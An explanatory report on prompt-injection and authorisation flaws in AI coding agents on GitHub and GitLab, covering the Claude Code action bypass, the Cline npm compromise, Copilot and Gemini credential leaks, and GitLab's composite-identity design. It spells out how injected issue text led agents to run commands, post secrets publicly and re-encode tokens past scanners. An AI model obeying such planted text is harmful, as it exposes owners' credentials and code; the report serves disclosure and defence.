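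Checking that the user who starts an agent can already change the code does not make the agent's input safe, because that user often did not write the text the agent will read, and other people may be able to edit it before the agent gets to it. The triggering user gains little by tricking an agent into making changes they could make themselves, but the people who wrote or edited the text may lack that access. A pipeline therefore has to establish who started the run, who wrote the text, and whether anyone changed the text after a trusted person authorised the run. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found coding agents that failed on each of these. Most of the cases were demonstrations, but the compromise of Cline's package in February 2026 reached users.

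### Who started the run

Anthropic's check once had an exception for GitHub Apps, which are accounts for programs that owners install for jobs such as updating dependencies. Their names end in "[bot]". The security researcher RyotaK (2026) found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the action accepted any account with this ending without looking up its permissions.

The exception rested on the assumption that an administrator had installed the app. But any app, like any person, can open an issue on a public repository, even if the app isn't installed there. An outsider could register an app, install it on their own repository, and use the resulting token to open an issue on the target repository. The issue would come from an account whose name ended in "[bot]", so the run would go ahead with the outsider's text.

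This attack worked only on automatic runs, in which the agent follows a prompt the owner wrote in advance. When someone mentioned @claude in a comment, the action also checked with GitHub whether the account belonged to a human, and an app failed that check.

RyotaK worked through the attack on a workflow that Anthropic used to sort issues in Claude Code's own repository. The malicious issue imitated an error message. Claude concluded that it had failed to read the issue and tried to recover by running the commands in the text. The commands revealed the job's environment variables, the settings and secrets a process receives when it starts. Because the workflow allowed Claude to update issues, Claude could then write the secrets into the public issue, where the attacker could read them.

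#### From an identity token to a write token

Among the secrets was a credential that let the job prove its identity. The action used it to obtain write access in three steps:

1. The job presents the credential to GitHub and receives an identity token, a signed statement of which workflow is running in which repository.
2. The job sends the identity token to Anthropic's server.
3. The server verifies the signature and returns a token for Anthropic's GitHub App, which can change the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

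This arrangement spares the owner from storing a permanent GitHub key. But anyone who copied the credential from the job's environment could follow the same steps to get a write token. Anthropic's server would verify GitHub's signature and issue the token, because the signature identifies the workflow and not the person making the request.

The write token covered only one repository, but other projects might depend on that repository. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the repository that holds the action's code. An attacker with a write token there could have altered that code, and projects that then fetched it would have run the attacker's version in the same environment as their own secrets. RyotaK considered every project that used the action at risk.

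RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later by requiring a human account for automatic runs too. On 17 January, RyotaK reported further weaknesses in Anthropic's configuration of its own workflows, and several rounds of fixes and new bypasses followed between February and April. RyotaK published the findings on 1 June, by which time version 1.0.94 of the action contained the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 on the ten-point CVSS severity scale and paid $4,800 in bounties.

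The "[bot]" attack was a demonstration, and RyotaK describes no criminal use of it. Owners can still reopen part of the gap. Anthropic's *Security* guide for the action warns that the action does not check the repository permissions of allowed bots. An owner who allows all bots therefore admits apps that anyone may have created.

### The Cline compromise

Some owners switch off the write-access check because a workflow that sorts bug reports is of little use if it ignores reports from strangers. Anthropic's action has a setting that lets chosen users, or everyone, start a run without write access. Anthropic's guide calls the setting a significant security risk and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as those that label issues.

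RyotaK argues that even a workflow that labels issues is not limited enough. The permission to label issues also lets an attacker edit or delete them, and the job needs a secret key to reach the model. Anthropic's example workflow was open to everyone, and many projects inherited this weakness.

The company behind the coding agent Cline added an open workflow of this kind on 21 December 2025. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude, which could run shell commands, would analyse it. Cline now considers this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

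The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the problem later that month. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), Khan describes tests in a copy of Cline's repository. An issue title was made to look like a tool error and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The workflow ran on Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's public competition, yet Claude installed the package in every test. Khan does not give the number of tests. The package could run its own script during installation, so Claude could not inspect the code first.

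Claude ran in the issue-sorting job, which could read Cline's code and edit issues but could not change the code. That job shared a cache with the one that published Cline's nightly test versions. GitHub keeps caches so that jobs do not have to download the same libraries each time, and any workflow on the main branch can write to them. An attacker in control of the issue-sorting job could replace the stored libraries with altered ones. The nightly job would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens, which worked for ordinary releases as well as nightly ones.

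Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent several reminders, but Cline did not act until Khan published the details on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the workflow and begun to replace its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Cline checked the deletion on a management page, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. The next day, Khan forwarded an anonymous message from someone who said they had working tokens for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

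On 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes from the previous version were the version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity estimated that the program was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in that period, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

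This attack harmed people by installing software on their machines without their consent. The AI Incident Database lists Cline, its users and software developers as the harmed parties. Cline found no theft of user data and no tampering with its source code or editor extensions. The effects stayed small largely because the attacker chose to install something harmless, though they could have used the same token to distribute malware.

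It is less certain that the attacker obtained the token through prompt injection. Cline's post-mortem explains how a malicious issue could have led to the publishing tokens but does not identify one that did. Khan found signs of cache tampering in nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public. Khan calls the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious way in, but not a confirmed one. Cline also had later chances to prevent the release. If it had revoked the right token on 9 February, the attacker could not have published on 17 February.

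Cline has since removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm with short-lived identity tokens instead of a stored token like the one that still worked after its clean-up. But as RyotaK's attack on Anthropic's action showed, this also depends on preventing strangers from interfering with the job that requests the tokens.

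### Who wrote the text

Even a perfect check on the user who triggers the agent does not establish who wrote the text it will read. Before version 1.0.74 of Anthropic's action, a trusted user who asked Claude to look at a stranger's pull request could cause the stranger's code to run. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, the action fixes this by restoring certain configuration files from the project's own branch before Claude starts, instead of using the contributor's versions. Instruction files pose a similar problem because the harness also trusts them based on their location.

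Ordinary text can do similar damage. On 15 April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, developed partly with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces the disclosure. The name is a pun on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. In these attacks, GitHub was that channel, carrying the attacker's instructions to the agent and the stolen credentials back to the attacker.

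The attacks differed in whether a trusted person had to start the run and in what that person could see.

| Agent | Location of the attacker's text | Did a trusted person have to start the run? | Was the text visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | No, opening the pull request was enough | Yes |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments on it | No, the issue or comment was enough | Yes |
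| GitHub's Copilot agent | HTML comment inside an issue | Yes, by assigning the issue to Copilot | Only in the issue's source text |

The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents worked even though the malicious text was visible, because nobody had to read it before the run began. Anthropic's action pasted the pull request's title into the prompt. Claude ran the attacker's commands and posted the results, including the project's model key and GitHub token, as if they were a security finding. The Gemini agent published its own model key in a public issue. A maintainer might have noticed these posts afterwards, but by then anyone could have copied the credentials. Guan adds that Claude's output also appeared in the job's log, which few people read.

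The attack through a pull request works on fewer projects than the table might suggest. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from runs started by an outsider's proposed change from their own copy of a project. The attack works only if the owner has chosen a trigger that gives the run access to them. Workflows that respond to issues lack this protection, so an issue was enough in Cline's case. Microsoft (2026) separately found that Anthropic's Claude Code action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted text such as issues.

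#### A trusted person and a hidden comment

The attack on Copilot got past a permission check that worked as intended. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that only users with write access can start the agent. Guan's attacker relied on a maintainer to start it. The attacker filed an issue with a harmless request for debugging help and put further instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub stores but does not display. A maintainer who read the page and assigned the issue to Copilot approved only the visible request, but the agent also received the hidden instructions.

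GitHub had added three technical defences against credential theft, and Guan got around them all. GitHub removed secrets from the agent's command shell, but the shell could inspect other processes that still held them. GitHub also scanned the agent's changes for the prefixes that identify its tokens, but simple re-encoding hid them. A firewall blocked most of the internet but had to allow GitHub, so the agent put the encoded secrets in a file in its own pull request.

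Guan's result conflicts with GitHub's documentation. GitHub says it does not pass HTML comments in issues to Copilot. Khan had already mentioned this rule in *Copilot or Coconspirator* (adnanthekhan), whose latest entries date from December 2025. Khan's mention suggests the filter existed and missed Guan's comment, but Guan does not date the test, so the test may have come before the filter.

#### The vendors' responses

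Google, GitHub and Anthropic confirmed the findings and paid bounties of $1,337, $500 and $100 respectively. Anthropic rated the flaw in its review agent 9.4 (critical) and blocked the one command Guan had used to list the secrets. It also said the action was not designed to withstand prompt injection. Google added warnings to the model's instructions. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan argues that Anthropic and Google did not fix the underlying problem, because their agents could still use more tools than they needed. Guan did not attempt a full attack on Anthropic's fixed version, so the criticism of that version is a judgement about its design.

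GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the case and then called the exposure an architectural limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* criticises the companies for not publishing security advisories, which left users of older versions unaware of the risk. Guan's attacks were demonstrations, and the disclosure reports no thefts by anyone else.

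According to Anthropic's guide for its main Claude Code action, an owner can list the people whose comments Claude may read, and the action drops all other comments. This suits an agent that works on a maintainer's requests, but it doesn't help one that handles bug reports from the public. For text from outsiders, the guide recommends that someone review the raw source before Claude processes it, because new ways of hiding text may get past the action's filters.

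### Whether the text changed after authorisation

Reading the raw source helps only if the agent later receives the same text. Khan showed in 2025 that Copilot might receive different text. The attacker files a reasonable feature request and waits for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot. Within seconds of the assignment, before Copilot reads the issue, the attacker adds instructions to it, then restores the original wording and deletes the record of the edit.

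Khan considers this worse than hiding text where people rarely look. A maintainer who checks the source carefully can find a hidden comment, but here the malicious text did not exist when the maintainer approved the request. Afterwards, the issue again showed only that request.

In Khan's demonstration, the added text told Copilot to create a workflow that exposed the project's secrets. GitHub required a person with write access to approve any workflow run that Copilot triggered. The rule did not cover runs that other people triggered, so the attacker could start the new workflow by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch. Khan reported the attack on 21 May 2025, two days after GitHub released the agent. GitHub closed the pull request route within days and fixed the timing problem in July. François Proulx of Boost Security independently found the vulnerability a few days after Khan.

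RyotaK found a way to do the same to an issue that a trusted person had written. The attacker first created an issue that made an open issue-sorting workflow reveal a token with permission to edit issues. They then waited for a maintainer to write an issue that mentioned @claude, and used the token to change it before Claude, running in a second workflow, fetched the text. Checks on who started the run and who wrote the issue would have passed, because both still pointed to a maintainer, although part of the text now came from the attacker. From there, the attacker could obtain the write token through the identity exchange.

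Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run was triggered. This defence depends on the action accurately recording the trigger time.

#### A run tied to the wrong event

In August 2026, the code-review company CodeAnt reported that Anthropic's action could get the time wrong. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, describes projects where a maintainer starts Claude by putting a particular label on an issue. The action is supposed to include a comment only if

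*t* ≤ *T*

where *t* is the time when someone wrote or last edited the comment and *T* is the time when the maintainer applied the label. To find *T*, version 1.0.185 of the action looked through the issue's history and took the most recent event in which anyone had applied a label with that name. It did not check that this was the event that had passed the test for write access.

The attacker in this case is a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can comment and manage labels but not change code. In CodeAnt's test, a maintainer applies the label at 10:01. The collaborator posts a comment at 10:02, then removes the label and puts it back at 10:03. If the maintainer's run has not looked up the history by then, it finds the 10:03 event, uses that as its starting time and lets the comment in. The collaborator's own attempt to start a run fails, but it still creates the event that gives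 the maintainer's run the wrong starting time.

CodeAnt changed one condition at a time to confirm the cause:

| Events after the maintainer's label at 10:01 | Cutoff used | Collaborator's comment |
|---|---|---|
| None that affect labels | 10:01 | Excluded |
| Collaborator applies a different label | 10:01 | Excluded |
| Collaborator reapplies the same label | 10:03 | Included |
| Collaborator reapplies the same label, but the action accepts only the maintainer's events | 10:01 | Excluded |

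The maintainer asked the agent to copy the latest release approval value from the discussion into a file, and the collaborator posted a comment with a false value. When the comment reached the agent, it wrote the false value to the file, committed the change and pushed it. Training a model to refuse injected commands does not help against this, because the comment contained no instruction.

CodeAnt ran the action's real code for checking permissions and assembling the prompt, and all three repetitions gave the same result. It tested the write to the repository with a local repository, fake credentials and a local stand-in for the model service. The test shows that the comment could reach the prompt of a run with write access, but not how often Claude would act on it in a real project. An attacker would also need the triage role, a task whose result depended on the comment, and enough time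 before the run looked up the label. CodeAnt does not describe any use of the flaw against a real project.

According to CodeAnt, Anthropic confirmed the flaw on 13 August 2026, eight days after receiving the report, and rated it 7.5 (high). Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly, so CodeAnt is the only source for the confirmation and the rating. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* gives the same dates, but it also comes from CodeAnt and does not independently confirm them. On 24 August the report was still open, with no confirmed fix.

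CodeAnt recommends that the action record which event authorised the run and use that same event when it collects comments. Checking only that the same person applied the label would stop the collaborator, but the action could still confuse two events by the same maintainer. Until Anthropic confirms a fix, CodeAnt advises owners to let only people with write access apply the label that starts Claude.

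## What a composite identity is and how it decides access

Once a trusted user has started an agent, the platform has to decide whose permissions the agent acts with. GitLab (2025) described this problem when it announced composite identities that January. Until then, an account had belonged either to a person or to a machine. A coding agent works unattended like a machine, but at a person's request, and it needs access to things that person can see.

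Neither a machine account nor the user's own account is enough by itself. Suppose an employee who cannot open a confidential issue asks an agent to summarise it. If the agent uses a machine account that can read the issue, the employee learns what it contains, and the agent is a confused deputy even without an outside attacker. If the agent uses the employee's own account, it cannot open the issue either, but the project's history records everything the agent does as the employee's work.

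GitLab's *Composite Identity for Service Accounts*, the original proposal for the feature, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to write tests. The user must have access to the project, and the record must show that an agent wrote the tests and which user requested them. A service account could show that an agent had done the work, but GitLab had no way to link a human to the account or its tokens.

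A composite identity is a credential that links an agent's service account to the user who triggered the agent and allows an action only if both have permission for it. GitLab introduced it in version 17.8 for an integration with Amazon's coding agent, Amazon Q. It now comes with the Duo Agent Platform, the GitLab product that runs flows.

### Service accounts, impersonation and delegation

Some programs work well with a service account alone. GitHub Apps can operate in much the same way by using an installation access token. According to GitHub, whether a request made with this token succeeds depends only on the app's permissions. This suits a program that updates dependencies, because it does the same job whoever starts it. It is riskier for an agent that accepts requests in ordinary language, because everyone who can give the agent a task gains some use of its full access.

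The opposite arrangement is impersonation, in which the agent appears as the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the term for OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to online accounts. If program A impersonates user B, A has B's rights within some defined limits, and a system that receives A's token cannot tell A from B. The token may expire quickly or work only once, but while it works, the system treats A's actions as B's.

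An agent on a developer's machine comes close to this when it runs commands under the developer's own account. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and has very broad access. The post adds that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to hold someone to an action they took, because the user may not have understood or agreed to what the agent did.

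Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and acts as the user's representative. Jones and colleagues describe how to express this in a JSON Web Token, a common token format made up of statements called claims. If an agent worked for a developer named Ana, the "sub" (subject) claim would identify Ana and the "act" (actor) claim would identify the agent. They note that people sometimes call this a composite token because it contains information about more than one party. If one agent passes work to another, the token can also list the earlier actors, but a server must not consider them when deciding on access.

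RFC 8693 standardises how a token identifies the two parties, but not how a server should combine their permissions. It leaves the trust model to each deployment and does not require both parties to have access. A server could therefore follow the standard, log the agent's name and still let the agent do everything Ana can do. GitLab's composite identity limits the agent by requiring the service account to have access too.

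GitHub applies a similar condition to apps that act for a user. GitHub says an app's user access token has only the permissions that both the user and the app have. If the app can write to a repository but the user can only read it, the token allows only reading. The two platforms differ more in how they record actions. GitHub attributes an action taken with such a token to the user and shows the app's badge with it, whereas GitLab attributes most of an agent's actions to the service account.

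| Arrangement | Whose permissions count | Who appears in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Service account alone | The agent's | The agent |
| Impersonation | The user's, within the token's limits | The user |
| Delegation under RFC 8693 | Left to each deployment | Both |
| Composite identity | Both, and both must allow the action | Both |

### Guidance from the OpenID Foundation and NIST

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains several of the standards that websites use for signing in, also favours delegation. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent. Many systems log an agent's request as if the user had made it. With both identifiers in the token, the server that enforces permissions can record who authorised an action and which agent carried it out. The paper also recommends keeping an agent's permissions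 consistent with those of the people who will see its output, so that the agent doesn't reveal information they aren't allowed to see, such as the confidential issue that the employee asked to have summarised.

South describes several possible designs for agent identity, two of which resemble GitLab's. An enhanced service account is a machine account with extra information attached, such as the model's name and version. South expects companies to adopt this design first. A delegated sub-identity derives from a user's session and cannot be separated from that user's authority. GitLab combines elements of both. Its agents have lasting accounts of their own, but when a person starts a run, the agent can use its account only together with that person's permissions.

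The white paper warns that if vendors each build their own system, developers will have to write a separate integration for each one and deal with a different set of weaknesses each time. There is still no agreed format to prevent this. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026), an individual's draft rather than an adopted standard, proposes a common way to represent agents and other delegated actors across several types of token. McGuinness argues that the "act" claim is a useful building block but that existing standards use it inconsistently.

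NIST has so far published more questions than rules about agent identity. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how systems should handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. They listed software development and deployment as one possible use case for a demonstration project. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses.

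The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence) reports that the project has released a summary of the responses and is still inviting comments. The practice guide that Booth and colleagues planned, with worked examples built from commercial products, has not been published. The blog post takes a firmer position than the concept paper. It says that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. GitLab's design fits that description, although NIST does not discuss GitLab.

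### How GitLab creates and checks the token

GitLab prepares an agent's account well before anyone uses it. GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform*, a design document, divides the work among people with different levels of authority:

1. The owner of a top-level group adds a flow to the group, and GitLab creates a service account for it.
2. A maintainer of a project in that group adds the flow to the project. GitLab makes the service account a member of the project with the Developer role.
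3. A user who has at least the Developer role starts the agent, for example by mentioning it in a comment or assigning it an issue.
4. GitLab generates a composite identity token for the run and starts a job on a runner.

GitLab also considered giving each agent one account for the whole installation, so that everyone could call on the same "@claude", which would have been easier to remember. But according to the design document, a flaw in composite identity could then affect every user of GitLab.com, whereas separate accounts for each group would limit the damage.

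The token is an OAuth access token that belongs to the service account. An OAuth token has a list of scopes, which normally describe the kinds of operation it permits, such as using the API. GitLab's developer guide, *Composite Identity*, explains that GitLab adds a scope for the triggering user. If Ana's account number is 123, the extra scope is "user:123". OAuth usually requires the account's owner to consent in a browser, but a service account cannot sign in, so GitLab's features create the token directly.

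In the RFC 8693 example, the token's subject is the user and a separate "act" claim identifies the agent. GitLab reverses this by issuing the token to the agent and listing the user among its scopes. Both formats identify the same two parties, but software that looks for an "act" claim would need extra code to read GitLab's version. South's white paper warns about this kind of incompatibility.

When the agent sends a request, GitLab reads the user's ID from the token and treats that person as the current user. Any part of the platform that depends on the current user then works as if that person had made the request. GitLab refuses the request unless both the user and the service account can access the resource. It checks this for every API request, so permission to read one project does not carry over to another.

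An agent working for Ana can open only what both of them have access to, so it cannot show her a project that only it can open or read a confidential issue that only she can open. A token without a user could otherwise give the agent the service account's full access, so GitLab denies all access to a composite identity that has no link to a human. For the same reason, a service account set up for composite identity cannot also work as an ordinary service account.

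Composite identity covers flows and agents that run on runners, but not GitLab's chat or flows that start on a schedule.

### Which projects a run can reach

GitLab's rule has one part for projects and another for roles. Let *P*(user) be the set of projects the user can access, and *P*(agent) the set to which someone has added the service account. The run can reach

*P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent)

that is, the projects in both sets. In each of them, its role is

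min(user's role, agent's role)

where "min" means the more restrictive of the two. GitLab ranks Reporter below Developer, Developer below Maintainer and Maintainer below Owner. If "no access" counts as the lowest role of all, the second formula covers both parts, because the lower of "no access" and any other role is "no access".

Suppose a group has four private projects, A, B, C and D. Ana is a Maintainer on A and B and a Developer on C, and she has no access to D. Maintainers have added the agent's service account to A, C and D as a Developer. Ana mentions the agent in a comment on A.

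| Project | Ana's role | Agent's role | Role of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maintainer | Developer | Developer |
| B | Maintainer | None | No access |
| C | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| D | None | Developer | No access |

The run can therefore work on A and C as a Developer. If it had used the service account's permissions alone, it would also have reached D, and Ana could have used the agent to read a project she can't access. If the agent had impersonated Ana with all her rights, it would have reached B, where nobody had approved its access, and it would have had a Maintainer's powers on both A and B. A Maintainer can change a project's settings, which a coding agent seldom needs to do.

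Ana's request concerned only A, but the run can also open C. GitLab's user guide, *Composite identity*, confirms that a flow can reach a project like C even if the user has never run the flow there. GitLab calculates access from the two accounts, not from the task, so an injected instruction in A could send the agent to C.

The user's role can also lower the agent's. Ana must be at least a Developer in the project where she starts the run, but she might have a lower role in another project the run can reach. If she were only a Reporter on C, the run would have only that role there too. It could read the code but not push changes, even though the service account could push them for another user.

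At the other extreme, a user such as the Owner of the top-level group has access to everything in the group, so the run can reach every project in it that the service account has been added to. In the example, an Owner's run would reach A, C and D. It would still have the Developer role in each, because the agent's role is lower than the Owner's.

### Who appears as the author

What a run may do and who gets the credit or blame for it are separate questions. A single change can produce a merge request, one or more commits, and comments, and GitLab does not give them all the same author. Git also records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history, for every commit. They are usually the same person.

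If Ana starts a run and the agent pushes its commits with git, GitLab records them as follows:

| Record | Person or account shown |
|---|---|
| Author of the merge request | Ana |
| Author of the commit | The service account |
| Committer of the commit | Ana |
| Author of a comment | The service account, or Ana under a new setting |
| Author of an entry in the audit log | The service account, "on behalf of" Ana |

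#### Why the human is the merge request's author

By default, GitLab does not let the author of a merge request approve it. If the service account were the author, Ana could ask the agent for a change and then approve it herself. Her approval would count as a second person's review, although she was the only human involved. If a hidden instruction had altered the change, it could be merged without anyone else having to review it.

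GitLab avoids this by making Ana the author of the merge request even though the service account opens it. The ordinary rule against self-approval then applies to her, so someone else has to approve the change.

A stricter, optional rule bars everyone who committed to a merge request from approving it. GitLab applies the rule by comparing email addresses with the one in Git's committer field. If the service account were the committer, the rule would exclude the agent but not Ana. GitLab therefore records Ana as the committer and the service account as the author, to show that an agent generated the code.

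When the agent makes a commit through GitLab's API, GitLab may sign the commit and replace the committer with its own identity. In that case, the rule checks the commit's author instead of the committer. The default rule still stops Ana from approving the merge request, because that rule does not depend on the commit.

GitLab also has a compliance reason for this arrangement. Rules such as SOC 2, an audit standard for service companies, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, typically bar people from approving their own changes for production. GitLab argues that, for compliance purposes, asking an AI system to write code counts as writing it yourself.

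This makes sense as a rule about responsibility, because otherwise anyone could avoid a second review by having an agent write the code. It is less convincing as an account of who decided what the code should do. After a successful prompt injection, Ana would appear as the author of a merge request whose contents she never asked for. An investigator could at least see from the commit's author field that the code came from an agent.

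#### How GitHub's coding agent identifies itself

GitHub faced the same problem with Copilot and made the opposite choice about authorship. Copilot opens pull requests under its own identity, so anyone can see that an AI system produced them. It is also listed as the author of each commit, with the human who assigned the task as co-author.

That leaves open which human gave the task. If one person files an issue and another assigns it to Copilot, GitHub treats the person who assigned it as the one who issued the directive. GitHub's principles also require an agent to operate under the permissions of the user who started it. In Aonan Guan's attack, a stranger hid instructions in an issue and a maintainer assigned it to Copilot, so the maintainer would be the co-author.

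Copilot is the author of the pull request, so a rule that only stopped authors from approving their own work would still let the person who requested the pull request approve it. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, however, if a repository requires approvals, the requester's approval does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve the change. Copilot also cannot approve or merge its own pull requests.

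Both platforms therefore require a second person to approve the change if the project requires approval. GitLab's existing rule against self-approval works without changes because the human is already the author. GitHub needs a special rule for agents, and so would any outside tool that checks for self-approval. But GitHub's record is easier to read because the pull request immediately shows that an agent wrote it.

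Since March 2026, each Copilot commit message has included a link to the log of the session that produced the commit. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes this as a way for reviewers to find out why Copilot made a change. In April, Copilot began to sign its commits, which GitHub then marks as "Verified". Before that, it could not work in repositories that accept only signed commits.

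GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) explains that the signature gives confidence that Copilot made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. The signature does not authenticate the instructions Copilot followed. If a hidden comment in an issue led Copilot to write malicious code, the commit would still be marked "Verified".

#### Comments and the audit log

GitLab treats the service account as the author of a comment if the agent made the request with its composite token, and the human as the author if a human made the request and only mentioned the agent. For example, someone who asks two AI reviewers to look at a merge request remains the author of that action. GitLab still checks that both reviewers have access to the merge request.

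The audit log, which administrators use to investigate incidents, has also recorded both identities since version 19.3. If Ana's agent makes a change, the entry lists the service account as the author and adds "on behalf of" and Ana's username. It also stores her details separately, so investigators can search for everything that agents did at her request.

GitLab is now changing the rule for comments. GitLab says that when two settings are both on, the human who started the session is stored as the author of the agent's comments and status messages, such as the notice that a run has finished. This matches merge requests, where the human is already the author. But the original proposal was meant to keep an agent's activity distinct from a human's, and with both settings on, the author field no longer distinguishes them, so readers will need some other sign that an agent wrote the comment.

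## How composite identities complicate access control

A composite identity determines whose permissions count, but GitLab's access check does not depend on the text that led the agent to make a request. After an agent reads a stranger's instruction, it still sends requests with the same token and on behalf of the same user. The check therefore refuses an injected request only if it would also refuse the same request from an agent nobody had tampered with.

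### Why an injected action passes the check

The argument has three premises:

1. GitLab allows a request if both the triggering user and the agent's service account may perform that operation on that resource.
2. A prompt injection changes neither account. It changes only the requests that the model makes.
3. To be useful, an agent needs real permissions, such as reading private code and posting comments.

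It follows that GitLab will allow an injected request that falls within the permissions the two accounts share. For a user *u*, an agent *g*, an operation *o* and a resource *r*, the rule is

*allow*(*u*, *g*, *o*, *r*) = *can*(*u*, *o*, *r*) and *can*(*g*, *o*, *r*)

The formula includes neither the user's request nor the stranger's text, so the result is the same whichever one the agent follows.

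In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a much wider class of checks. Their proof covers any check that ignores the content and length of what the agent sends, even one that considers the purpose of the task and the type of data. If such a check lets an agent post harmless, publicly readable comments, it must also allow a comment that contains a secret, because nothing it examines has changed. The proof applies only to places where the agent may legitimately write and outsiders can read, such as public issues, which are often the agent's job to answer.

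### The original confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy's example was a compiler on computers shared by Tymshare's customers. Tymshare had let the compiler write files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

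Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. The operating system gave the compiler no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file.

A rule like GitLab's, which requires both the user and the program to have permission, would have protected the billing records, because the user could not write to them. It would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because the user could not write to that file either. The rule suits a program that acts only for its user but causes problems for one that also has tasks of its own.

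Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" in Hardy's sense, for an agent that can access a resource its authenticated user cannot, such as the confidential issue in the earlier example. A composite identity prevents this. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to an agent manipulated by injected content into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. In that case the agent has permission, and under a composite identity the user must have it too. The attacker lacks permission, but GitLab doesn't check the attacker's account because the attacker did not start the run.

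### A stranger's issue in Ana's project

In the earlier example, Ana was a Maintainer on projects A and B and a Developer on C, with no access to D. The agent's service account was a Developer on A, C and D. Now suppose A is public and the other three remain private. A stranger files a bug report in A with a hidden instruction to find a file in C and quote it in the reply. Ana asks the agent to look into the bug. If the model follows the instruction, GitLab checks each request separately. The table also shows what would happen if the stranger asked for a file in B or D.

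| Request | Does Ana have permission? | Does the agent have permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stranger's issue in A | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read a file in B | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read a file in C | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read a file in D | No | Yes | Refused |
| Post a comment on the issue in A | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

Ana could have read the file in C or commented on A herself, so there is no reason for GitLab to refuse either request, but doing both publishes private code. The runner's sandbox does not prevent this, because A belongs to the same top-level group and the agent may write there. GitLab's records would link the comment to the service account and to Ana, but not to the stranger who wanted it posted.

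The attack also depends on which tools the flow's agent may use. Each flow definition lists these tools, and this flow's list would need to include one that reads files in other projects and one that posts comments.

### Whether narrower permissions solve the problem

The two refusals in the table are useful, because neither account's permissions alone would have protected both B and D. But giving Ana a lower role on C would not have prevented the leak, because even a Reporter can read code.

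GitLab's developer guide, *Composite Identity*, recommends tightly scoped service accounts for customers' own flows. If the account that worked on A belonged to no other project, the agent could not read C or leak its contents, but it also could not help with work that spans both projects. A public project can also contain secrets, such as a confidential issue about an unfixed vulnerability. An agent that must read this issue to repair the code could quote it in a public comment.

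Tran-Truong and colleagues tested how far an agent's permissions can be narrowed, using a system called DelegateGuard that gives the agent a separate grant for each task. Each grant lists the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform and where it may send data. If the agent passes work to another agent, it can pass on only a narrower grant. The researchers built five workflows, including contract summaries and code review, and ran them 90 times with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Half the runs contained a planted instruction.

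Without restrictions, the model leaked data in 38 of the 45 attacked runs. DelegateGuard reduced this to nine, and the agents still completed all 45 runs that contained no attack. All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent had information about an unpublished vulnerability and its task was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Each of the five workflows was attacked nine times, so DelegateGuard stopped none of the attacks on code review and all of the attacks on the other four.

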